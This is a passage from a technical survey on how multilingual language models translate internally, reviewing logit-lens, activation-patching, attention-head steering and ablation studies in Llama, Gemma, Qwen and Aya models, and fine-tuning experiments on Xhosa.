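*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares translation with factual recall in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. In the translation task, the model was given an English word, such as "mammal", and told to translate it. According to the logit lens, the English word reached the last position by about layer 17, and the conversion into the target language ran until about layer 25, though one of the paper's captions puts the start of the conversion nearer layer 15. Because the source word was already English, its appearance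 in the middle layers is not evidence that the model uses English as a pivot.

To find out which components did the converting, Lu and colleagues used activation patching and scored each component by the share of the lost probability that it restored:

$$\text{AIE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the correct output. In layers 22 to 25, the MLPs recovered 9.82% on average and the attention heads recovered 2.74%. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the conversion to the MLPs in layers 22 to 27, the last six in the model. This fits the earlier finding that models can translate without the attention step of a late layer if its MLP still runs.

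The recall task asked questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish about facts such as the main religion of Thailand. When the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the logit lens's ranking at around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21. The answer in the language of the question replaced it only in the very last layers. Late MLPs were again the most important components, so the same part of the model converts both words the user supplies and facts the model recalls into the output language.

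The model converts English words into the target language much less reliably when answering factual questions. It answered 21.3% of the non-English questions correctly, yet translated 56.1% of the same answers when asked to. In 21.7% of its wrong answers, the correct English word was the lens's top prediction at layer 21, but the model failed to translate it. The MLP activations in the two tasks were only partly alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5.

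Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average hidden state on recall questions from the average on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. When the model had the correct answer in English at that layer, it now converted it to the target language 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%. The rate rose most for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. So the model could often have converted the answer, but the recall question had not triggered the conversion.

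In the paper's appendix, the English answer was not in first place at layer 21 for 123 of the 508 correct answers, or about 24%. Either the model reached these answers by another route or the lens missed the English stage. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results come from one small model.

### Models with a more even mix of languages

If the closeness to English comes from the training data, training on a different mix of languages should change it. Trinley and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-8B with Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mix of 23 languages, and with a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese. When translating from English to Chinese, English had the highest probability in Llama 3.1 until the final layers, while Chinese did in most layers of the Chinese-adapted model. In Aya-23, several languages became readable between layers 20 and 27 of 32, including Japanese,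 which was neither the source nor the target, though English still had the highest probability. Over 54 translation tasks, Aya-23's curves differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages.

The English-to-Chinese example can't show whether Aya-23 pivots through English, because English was the source language. The Japanese signal is also uncertain. Trinley and colleagues tried to remove words that share tokens across languages, but they expect some overlap between Japanese and Chinese to remain. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting tokens only as English or non-English, since Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

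*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which English was neither the source nor the target language. Llama 2-7B often gave the English word a high probability across its layers. This effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the probability of the target-language word also rose earlier.

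A similar difference appears in ordinary text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 70B continuing a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own vegetables. The English word "vegetables" was readable in the hidden states before the model wrote "groenten". According to Trinley and colleagues, that work found such an English stage for about 50% of words in Aya-23 and about 70% in Gemma 2 27B. A more even mix of languages seems to weaken the English stage without removing it.

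### What the logit lens can get wrong

A nearly uniform distribution in the first half of Llama 2's layers doesn't show that those layers contain nothing relevant, because the output matrix may be unable to decode them.

Hidden states also carry information that no word stands for. Dumas and colleagues found that from layer 12 of Llama 2-7B, the hidden state carried the choice of output language, and patching it there could switch the output from Chinese to Italian. At that depth, the logit lens gave no noticeable probability to the answer in any language. Information that the answer should be in Italian guides later layers, but it need not make any particular Italian word more likely yet. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that anything not directly relevant to the next token enters their analysis only as noise.

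The tuned lens addresses the problem with early layers by learning a correction towards the model's final prediction. This is an improvement for most purposes but a serious drawback for finding a hidden English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues decided against it. Suppose the hidden state at layer 20 is close to "flower" and the model ends up writing "花". The correction is trained to turn the first into the second, so it may erase the evidence of English that the researcher is looking for.

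Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the choice of method matters on up to 12 models and 27 languages. For open-ended text, which has no list of correct words, they generated a few tokens from an intermediate layer and used a classifier to identify their language. The plain logit lens gave English far more weight than in the word-translation task, while the tuned lens shifted the weight to the language of the prompt.

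They also tried a method that decodes no words. It describes the hidden states of each language at a given layer as a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$, then computes which cloud a new hidden state most likely belongs to:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\pi_\ell\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_\ell,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{m}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m)}$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution and $\pi_\ell$ is the overall weight of language $\ell$. This method gave less weight to English and more to the language of the prompt than the plain logit lens did on the same hidden states. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, between 50% and 75% of their depth. But a cloud may reflect the script or topic of the texts as much as their language, and the method sometimes gave a single unrelated language more weight than the language of the prompt.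 Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things, and that none directly reveals an internal language.

The model can also decode its own hidden states. Dumas and colleagues inserted hidden states from the translation task into a prompt whose pattern makes the model repeat a given word. From layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, the model produced the translated word, which agrees with their patching results. This method uses the model's remaining layers instead of applying the output matrix prematurely, but it still detects only what the model can put into words.

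### Thinking in English, or in concepts close to English

If "the model thinks in English" is literally true, the model forms the English word and later layers translate it. The failed conversions in Llama 3.2 are the best evidence for this, since the right English answer was present and only the last step failed. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* also reports that steering vectors made from English text worked better than those made from other languages, even when the output was not in English. That would be hard to explain if the closeness to English were merely an artifact of the logit lens.

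But both findings are equally compatible with concepts that lie near English words, and other evidence favours that reading. The hidden states in Llama 2's English phase consist mostly of directions that don't correspond to any next word. Changing the training mix weakens the English phase or, in the Chinese-adapted model, largely replaces it with a Chinese one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use language-neutral circuits alongside language-specific ones, with English often dominant when languages compete, according to work by Lindsey and colleagues cited in *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025).

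The better explanation for everyday nouns is therefore that the model works with concepts biased towards its main training language, but the question is open for harder cases. A decisive test would be to translate between two languages that share a distinction English doesn't make. A model that went through English words should lose the distinction, whereas one that worked with concepts could keep it. Dumas and colleagues used only simple, picturable concepts, and they name the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the kind of word they left out.

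## Attention heads that set the target language and heads that keep the meaning

The patching experiments above mostly copied whole hidden states. A hidden state combines the output of every attention head and MLP below it, so copying one can show at what depth a model settles on the output language, but not which components are responsible. Lasnier and colleagues (ICML 2026) patched one attention head at a time while models translated whole sentences. They found a small set of "language heads", which mainly determine which language the model writes in, and another small set of "translation heads", which mainly preserve the meaning of the source sentence.

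The models were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The 20 translation directions were from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and from each of these ten languages into English.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

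A model that translates from examples has to work out which language to write in and that its output should have the same meaning as the source. Lasnier and colleagues made a separate corrupted prompt for each of these two parts of the task. The table shows such prompts for English to French, using invented examples that are shorter than real ones.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | What the examples leave open |
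|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The cat is asleep → Le chat dort | It is raining → Il pleut | Nothing |
| Language corrupted | The cat is asleep → El gato duerme | It is raining → Es regnet | Which language to write |
| Meaning corrupted | The cat is asleep → J'aime le fromage | It is raining → Le train est en retard | What the French should say |

All three prompts end with the same sentence to translate. One such sentence from the test set is "Soon after the outbreak of hostilities, Britain initiated a naval blockade of Germany", and its reference translation begins "Peu après". After the language-corrupted prompt, the Spanish "Poco" or the German "Kurz" would be as reasonable a start as "Peu". The meaning-corrupted prompt strongly supports an answer in French but gives little support for "Peu" as the first word.

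The experimenter then patches each attention head's average output from clean prompts into a corrupted run. The score is $\Delta_l$ from the first section, the rise in the correct token's log probability. If the patch raised the probability of "Peu" from 5% to 20%, for instance, the score would be $\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.05 \approx 1.39$. Every head gets one score for each type of corruption.

Whole sentences pose a problem that single words do not, which is where in the translation to measure. Once the model has "Peu après le début" in front of it, French is the obvious choice whatever language the examples were in, so a patch would change little. For each sentence, Lasnier and colleagues therefore use the position where the clean and corrupted predictions differ most:

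$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c,\, y_{<i}),\ p(\cdot \mid \tilde c,\, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde c$ the corrupted one, and $y_{<i}$ the reference translation up to token $i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

This precaution had a limited effect. In Gemma 3 4B, measuring at the first token gave the same top two language heads and much the same top translation heads. Gemma 3 12B translated about equally well whichever selection rule was used to choose the heads for steering, though smaller models were more sensitive to the choice. Earlier studies that looked only at single words therefore probably missed little by measuring one token. The number of examples also made little difference, and one pair was enough to identify the heads.

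### Where the heads are

Lasnier and colleagues found that only about 5 to 10 heads stood out, less than 1% of the total. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the two strongest language heads for English to French are in layers 17 and 24, or 50% and 71% of the way through the model. They also tested English to Chinese in Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers. Four of its top five translation heads are in layers 9, 12, 12 and 15, and the language heads they name are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30.

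To see whether the two sets are really different, Lasnier and colleagues computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the top 5% of heads the index was 0.13, and it typically stayed below 0.2 across models and directions. For two sets of equal size, 0.13 means that about 23% of the heads in each set also belong to the other, compared with about 5% for random sets of that size. The two functions therefore rely mostly, but not entirely, on different heads.

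By contrast, the same heads kept reappearing across translation directions. Even for Wolof, a West African language with little text available for training, the highest-scoring heads in Gemma 3 12B were largely those that mattered for French or Chinese, although their scores were lower. Language heads also scored lower when the target was English, presumably because a model trained mostly on English is already likely to write in it.

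The pattern was less distinct in weak models. In the smallest Gemma, more heads were highly involved, and several had negative scores, meaning that the clean activation made the right token less likely. In the Qwen models, which write Swahili poorly, hardly any heads stood out for translation into Swahili. Models thus seem to have a small set of specialised heads when they translate the language pair reasonably well.

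Sia and colleagues could switch off only about 10% of heads in GPT-Neo and BLOOM without harming translation, and so found no small specialised set. The two results are compatible, because a model needs many heads just to read a sentence and write a fluent one, and a search for heads it can't do without would find all of these. Patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt cancels out this shared work and leaves the heads that respond to the difference between the prompts.

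### Making a model translate without an instruction

If these heads carry the information that the model should translate into French, adding their usual output should make it do so without an instruction. Lasnier and colleagues tested this with a prompt that contained no examples, instruction or mention of a language. They took each selected head's average output from clean prompts, multiplied it by the steering coefficient $\alpha$, and added the result at that head.

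In Gemma 3 12B, steering 1% of heads from each set worked at least as well as an explicit instruction. Steered translations from English averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 on MetricX, where lower is better. With five examples in the prompt and no steering, the model averaged 37.5 and 4.1. The five-example average also includes translations into English, which usually score higher, so the gap for translations from English may be smaller than 2.6 BLEU.

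With steering, the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma came close to the scores they get when instructed, especially when translating into English. The 270-million-parameter version did far better with steering than with an instruction, but mainly because it is too small to follow instructions reliably.

Steering only one set of heads gave worse results, and the kind of error depended on which set was steered. Lasnier and colleagues show five English sentences that Gemma 3 12B was meant to translate into French. Steering only the translation heads produced five faithful translations, but two were in Chinese and one was in Spanish. When only the language heads were steered, the model answered two of the sentences with the single word "Vrai" ("True"). It translated the other three into good French, so the language heads were sometimes enough by themselves. Perhaps the model tends to restate a sentence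 when it has no other instruction, and restating an English sentence in French is translating it. The five sentences were chosen to show failures, so they do not indicate how often each kind occurs.

The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.5 and 3. When fewer heads were steered, each needed a larger coefficient. Negative values ruined the output, and very large ones could break the model. These tests covered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters translating from English into French and Swahili.

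The vectors come from runs with example translations, so someone has to supply examples once, but after that a few vectors replace the whole prompt. Vectors made from more examples generally gave better translations, as adding examples to a prompt would, but the benefit shrank slightly when there were many examples. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that so few vectors can hold only a limited amount of the information in many examples.

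### Switching the heads off

Steering shows that the heads are sufficient to start translation. To test whether they are also necessary, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B an ordinary instruction to translate and switched off the same heads. Switching off as few as 1% of heads substantially lowered translation quality, though how much depended on the translation direction.

| Heads switched off | Translating from English | Translating into English |
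|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Sharp collapse, with languages mixed within a sentence | Gradual decline, still in English |
| Translation heads | Gradual decline, with copied source text or poor translations | Drastic loss of quality, still in English |

One sentence about carbon emissions began in French, continued in Spanish with "dióxido de carbono" and ended in English copied from the source. BLEU makes this failure look especially severe because it measures word overlap. Without its translation heads, the model wrote fluent French but left out content, reducing two sentences about the scientific method to a single remark that science aims to understand the world around us.

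Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to English being the model's default. The model needs the language heads to override that default when it writes French. This agrees with Qian and Scherrer's finding that a request for English takes effect at a lower layer than a request for another language.

Switching off randomly chosen heads did not have the same effect, so the losses do not come simply from the model having fewer heads. The remaining heads also could not fully compensate. Models often compensate for the loss of one head, as noted earlier, but here several heads with similar functions were switched off together.

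### Meaning vectors work across languages

If translation heads carry something as general as "say the same thing", their vectors should not depend on the language pair. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining a language vector from one translation direction, such as English to French, with a meaning vector from another. Gemma 3 12B still translated into the language that the language vector specified, and the scores hardly changed with which direction the meaning vector came from, except that vectors from directions involving Wolof worked less well.

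Comparing the heads' output vectors supports the same conclusion. For the top translation head, the average outputs for different translation directions usually had cosine similarities between 0.7 and 0.9, while their similarity to the head's average output on ordinary web text was near zero. For the top language head, the vectors were highly similar only when the target language was the same. Otherwise the similarity fell to about the level of ordinary text, except for a few pairs with a common script or ancestry, such as Chinese and Japanese or Portuguese and Spanish. Wolof again had the lowest similarity, about 0.3 below other pairs.

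Decoding a vector with the model's output matrix, as in the logit lens, gives a rough idea of its content. In Gemma 3 4B, the French language vector decodes to tokens such as "French" and "Québec", and the Swahili one to "Tanzania" and "Kenya". Meaning vectors decode to fragments in many scripts, and the fragments are much the same for different translation directions. In the 12B model, however, the top tokens for the Swahili vector are mostly Japanese, Malay or Indonesian, and Polish. Steering with language vectors still works well in that model overall, so a vector can evidently be useful without resembling the words it promotes.

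Since a language vector contains little about translation itself, it might also change the language of other outputs, such as summaries. However, the results for Wolof suggest that steering only elicits an ability the model already has, so it has less effect where that ability is weak.

### Agreement and disagreement with a study of single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, had already searched for important heads with single words, mainly in Llama 2-7B. A typical prompt asked for the Chinese word for "cloud", and its counterfactual version replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing". They used path patching, a relative of activation patching. It replaces one head's output in the normal run with its output from the counterfactual run, while holding all other heads at their normal values. Only the MLPs and the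 residual stream can then pass the change on to the prediction. The score is the relative change in the correct token's logit, $y$:

$$\delta = \frac{\tilde y - y}{y}$$

Zhang and colleagues count a head as crucial if this change exceeds 1% in size. Fewer than 5% of heads qualified, nearly all of them in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their crucial heads. When they switched off these heads one after another, accuracy in translating English words into Chinese fell steeply, but switching off random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

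They also sorted the heads by what each one attends to. Source heads attend to the word to translate, indicator heads to signals such as a language name or a colon, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens. Lasnier and colleagues instead classify heads by what patching them restores, so a head can have a label in each scheme.

When Lasnier and colleagues ran their own method on Llama 2-7B, they could compare individual heads:

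| Head in Llama 2-7B | In the earlier study | In Lasnier and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, head 18; layer 14, head 10; layer 12, head 17; layer 16, head 26 | Four of Zhang and colleagues' top five | Language heads |
| Layer 15, head 9 | Zhang and colleagues' eighth | Third-ranked translation head |
| Layer 31, head 8 | Zhang and colleagues' first | Neither, with a score near zero |
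| Layer 9, head 25; layer 12, heads 15 and 28 | Three of the top five in a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues | Among the top five translation heads |

Four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads are language heads, probably because their main counterfactual removes the target language and leaves the source word in place, much like the language-corrupted prompt. The disagreement over the layer 31 head is harder to explain. The head may contribute something specific to each word. The method for sentences patches in an average over many prompts, which preserves what the prompts share, such as the target language, and blurs what is specific to each.

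The same averaging may explain another mismatch. *Token Alignment Heads* (2026) describes heads that map tokens of the source sentence to the target language as the model writes. Lasnier and colleagues did not find these heads among those they identified in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and attribute this to the different aim of their search. A head that fetches a particular source word may be essential for an accurate translation and still score poorly on their measure. The term "translation heads" therefore covers only the heads that signal that the output should match the source, and translation requires other heads too.

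### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on human translations of whole sentences, updating all parameters, only the selected heads, or an equal number of parameters in random components. The table gives BLEU scores, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after training on translation from English.

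| Parameters updated | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to German | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 45.9 |
| All | 20.4 | 30.3 | 27.9 | 40.2 |
| Selected heads | 21.3 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 46.2 |
| Random components | 16.9 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 46.1 |

Training only the selected heads matched full training on translation and avoided the loss of general knowledge. But training randomly chosen components also avoided that loss, and it produced about two thirds of the improvement in translation from English. The choice of heads mattered most for translation from Chinese to English, where training random components produced less than a quarter of the improvement.

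Some of the figures also warrant caution. For English-to-Chinese translation, the appendix of this preprint gives the selected heads 27.6 instead of 30.7, and 27.6 is barely above the result for random components. Zhang and colleagues say that 64 heads are enough, but their main results list 0.27 billion updated parameters, which one of their breakdowns assigns to 128 heads.

The NeurIPS version, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, uses a refined form of path patching. It treats the success of targeted fine-tuning as evidence that the components found with single words are also used to translate whole sentences. The overlap with the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found supports this more directly, because their method measures the heads' effect on sentences.

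Zhang and colleagues also compared the crucial heads before and after further training. Fine-tuning on translations hardly changed them, but continued training on a billion tokens of general multilingual text shifted them considerably. This suggests that light fine-tuning mostly makes better use of existing heads, while more extensive training can move the function to other heads.

### Why heads give a finer answer than layers

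In layer 12 of Llama 2-7B, heads 15 and 28 are translation heads and head 17 is a language head. Removing or patching the whole layer affects both functions at once, but patching single heads can separate them. This separation also let Lasnier and colleagues combine a language vector with a meaning vector from another translation direction.

The heads also help to explain an earlier result about layers. Dumas and colleagues found that copying a hidden state from layers 12 to 16 of the same model changed the output language but not yet the concept. Three of the named language heads are in layers 12, 14 and 16. This suggests a link, though the two studies used different prompts and language pairs. Most of the leading translation heads lie slightly lower, which is compatible with the concept arriving from layer 17 onwards. They may signal early that the output should match the source, with later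 components retrieving the content.

A map of the heads alone is incomplete because it leaves out the MLPs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MLPs up to layer 14 of Llama 2-7B had almost no effect on the correct token's logit. Many after layer 15 changed it by more than 5%, and the last one changed it by 70%. By comparison, a 1% change was enough for a head to count as crucial. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that late MLPs do most of the conversion into the target language. The heads probably supply information about the target language and the content to translate, which the MLPs above them turn into words.

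## Translation components that also serve other tasks

Lasnier and colleagues tested their language heads and translation heads only on translation. The same heads might also help a model answer a question or judge a sentence in a single language. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether translation has its own components or reuses those a model needs for tasks in a single language. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, and used a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, for part of the work.

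### The hypothesis and its predictions

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. A system with one can convert any source language into it, then convert it into any target language. For 24 languages, this takes 24 conversions into the interlingua and 24 out of it, whereas handling each translation direction separately would take 552. Lu, Keung and colleagues deliberately built such a component into a translation system in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018). Ordinary language models have no component designed for this, so any interlingua they use must have emerged in training.

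There was already some evidence that models use some of the same components for translation and other tasks. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found directions in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B that represented grammatical number, gender or tense across many languages. Changing these directions altered the grammar of the models' translations in predictable ways.

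Brinton and colleagues go further and propose that models translate largely by reusing the mechanisms of ordinary language modelling. The lower layers read the source sentence into shared features, and the upper layers write the target sentence from them, much as in the stages of inference described earlier. They derive three predictions:

- Ability in the source language and ability in the target language, measured separately, should predict how well a model translates between them.
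- Some components should affect both translation and tasks in a single language.
- Text in one language, without translations, should bring much of the improvement that parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) brings.

The hypothesis is only about how a fully trained model translates. Brinton and colleagues leave open whether a model needs parallel text in its original training to develop the shared features.

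### Predicting translation quality from each language alone

To test the first prediction, Brinton and colleagues fitted a regression to BLEU scores for translation between 18 languages, with two example translations in each prompt:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T$$

Here $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's scores on a test in the source and target language. A second version adds an interaction term, $\beta_{ST}\,(l_S \cdot l_T)$. The paper argues that if translation depended on components specific to particular language pairs, this version should predict BLEU clearly better than the first.

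They tried several measures of ability. MultiBLiMP pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Accuracy is how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and the margin is the average difference in log probability between the two. GlobalMMLU is a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in BLEU that each regression accounts for.

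| Measure of ability | Llama | Llama, with interaction | Aya | Aya, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| MultiBLiMP accuracy | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| MultiBLiMP margin | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| GlobalMMLU accuracy | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

GlobalMMLU was by far the best predictor, and the interaction term added almost nothing with any measure. Perplexity, the most direct measure of how well a model predicts text in a language, was almost useless as a predictor. One likely reason is that a token covers more text in some languages than in others, which makes per-token perplexities hard to compare.

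The interaction term is a weak test, however. Spanish and Portuguese might translate into each other unusually well because they are so similar, but the product of two test scores can't represent that. Another analysis in the paper tests this better by giving each language one value as a source and one as a target, estimated directly from the BLEU scores. These values accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama and 88% in Aya. The remaining 7 to 12% includes both noise and any effects specific to a language pair. This is good evidence against extensive mechanisms for particular pairs, but a translation mechanism that all pairs share would produce the same result.

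The link to ability in a single language may also have a simpler explanation. Languages with a lot of text on the web probably have more of everything in the training data, including translations, so a model would do well on both GlobalMMLU and translation in those languages whether or not the two tasks share any mechanism. Brinton and colleagues note that scores on individual MMLU subjects largely follow how well resourced a language is.

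### Scoring heads by swapping the source sentence

The second prediction is about the model's components, so Brinton and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter most for translation. They adapted a method from *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), which used it to find heads that determine, for example, whether a model answers in verse or prose. The method scores each head by its effect on the probability of a whole response, so it suits translations of full sentences.

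Take a correct translation $r$, such as "Le chat dort". One prompt, $p_{\text{orig}}$, ends with the sentence it translates, "The cat is asleep". A second prompt, $p_{\text{cf}}$, is identical except that it ends with an unrelated sentence, such as "It is raining". (The sentences are invented here for illustration.) The model's preference for the translation after the matching sentence is

$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

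where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to all of $r$. Each head has an activation $z_{\text{orig}}$ on the first prompt and $z_{\text{cf}}$ on the second. The head's indirect effect is the change in $M$ when only this activation changes:

$$\text{IE}(z) = M(z_{\text{orig}}) - M(z_{\text{cf}})$$

A head with a large positive score helps to make the correct translation likely. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every head and every example, so Brinton and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, the slope of $M$ as the activation changes:

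$$\text{IE}(z) \approx g \cdot (z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{cf}})$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the head's activation on the first prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give scores for all heads. This shortcut, called attribution patching, assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation, which is often false. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak match with exact scores for connections between components ($R^2$ = 0.27). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that the estimate can miss important components when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, because the gradient there is almost zero.

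*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the shortcut on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in question. For the five most important components, the average error was 20 to 53% of the range of true effects, depending on the task. The ranking of heads was more reliable. In GPT-2, the shortcut found 95% of the 20 most important heads for one well-studied task. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that heads chosen by the shortcut were about as good for steering as those chosen by exact patching. The translation scores are therefore probably good enough to pick out a group of important heads, but not to rank them precisely.

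### Three controls, and where the heads are

A head could get a high score simply because it reacts to any change of sentence. Brinton and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement under three other conditions:

| Condition | What the model has to produce | Does one of the two source sentences match? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The sentence in another language | Yes |
| Same-language control | A copy of the sentence | Yes |
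| Null cross-language control | An unrelated sentence in another language | No |
| Null same-language control | An unrelated sentence in the same language | No |

The strongest head in Llama, head 18 in layer 13, had an average effect of 1.08 in translation, 0.14 in copying, 0.20 in the null cross-language control and 0.05 in the null same-language control. Together, the top ten heads had 5.2 times as large an effect in translation as in the null cross-language control in Llama, and 4.3 times as large in Aya.

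These heads contributed little to copying, a single-language task, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. The best defence is that a model can copy a sentence token by token without representing its meaning, so it wouldn't need an interlingua. Either way, a head that matters for translation doesn't necessarily matter for everything else a model does with a sentence.

Llama and Aya each have 32 layers. The top ten heads are all in layers 13 and 14 in Llama and in layers 15 to 20 in Aya. The Llama heads are close to the depth where Sia and colleagues located task recognition for translation in the same model. But the swap changes only the sentence to translate, not the task or the languages, so these heads seem to bring the content of the sentence to the end of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues instead looked for heads that signal the target language or the requirement to preserve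 meaning.

Brinton and colleagues computed the scores for all 56 translation directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, with 100 examples for each. Nine of the ten top heads in Llama were among the 30 strongest in every direction, and the tenth was among them in 55 of the 56. The reuse was almost as complete in Aya. Each head's score also nearly always had the same sign across directions, whether the head favoured the correct translation or opposed it. Hindi and Hebrew differed somewhat from the other languages.

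This is strong evidence that language pairs share attention heads, and it agrees with what Lasnier and colleagues found by another method. It doesn't yet show that translation shares heads with other tasks.

The scores also cover only a small part of the process, because Brinton and colleagues patched each head only at the last position of the source prompt. By their account, much of the reading happens earlier, while the model processes the words of the source sentence. The scores would miss heads that help build the shared features at those positions.

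### Removing the heads

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest positive scores and replaced their outputs with averages over translation prompts, this time at every position. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads in the same layers. BLEU fell for all eight target languages in both models, by roughly twice as much as with the random heads.

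Removing the same heads while the model answered GlobalMMLU questions (400 per language) shrank the margin between the log probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. The effect was again larger than with random heads. This is the paper's main evidence that translation and tasks in one language share components.

The evidence that translation heads also serve grammar is much weaker. In Llama, removing the ten translation heads lowered the average MultiBLiMP margin by 0.092, from 8.64, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.069. In Aya, removing random heads lowered the margin more than removing the translation heads did (0.045 compared with 0.026). Brinton and colleagues note that removing the translation heads lowered the margin in all eight languages, but removing random heads lowered it in seven of the eight in both models. Their conclusion that translation components overlap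 with those for "monolingual grammatical behavior" therefore goes further than this result supports.

Heads with negative scores give somewhat better evidence that translation components also serve other tasks. Removing the ten heads that most opposed the correct translation raised the grammar margin in all eight languages, by an average of 0.179 in Llama, while removing random heads made almost no difference. The negative heads may play a specific role in both tasks, or they may just make the model less certain about everything.

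Even the result for question answering doesn't establish that it shares a computation with translation. One head can pass on a sentence's meaning in a translation prompt and something else in a multiple-choice question, and removing it would harm both tasks. The heads may also have a general function that almost any task needs, such as bringing earlier content to the current position. Removing random heads is a limited control, since most heads have little effect on any task. A stronger test would be to patch a head's activation from one task into the other and check whether it still conveys the same content.

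### Improving translation without translations

To test the third prediction, Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B on Xhosa, a South African language that both models handled poorly. They trained one version of each model on ordinary text, 80% in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. They trained the other on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, in both directions. Each run used 100 million tokens and LoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method described earlier. The table shows BLEU scores.

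| Model | Direction | Before | Monolingual text | Parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya | Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama | English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya | English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| Llama | French to English | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |
| TinyAya | French to English | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |

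For Xhosa-to-English translation, monolingual text produced 99% of the improvement that parallel text did in Llama and 73% in TinyAya, even though the monolingual text was not selected to contain translations. The models could already translate, and apparently mostly needed better knowledge of Xhosa.

In the other direction, from English to Xhosa, monolingual text gave Llama less than 40% of the improvement. All the scores into Xhosa stayed below 5 BLEU, which is too low for useful translation, so the evidence mainly concerns reading a new language rather than writing it.

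The parallel condition may also have been a weak comparison. It contained no French or German text to maintain the model's ability in those languages, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why translation from French got worse. When they fine-tuned Llama on Thai, parallel text lowered the English-to-Thai score from 15.21 to 10.31, while monolingual text left it unchanged. Neither kind of text consistently helped with German or Thai, which the model already translated well.

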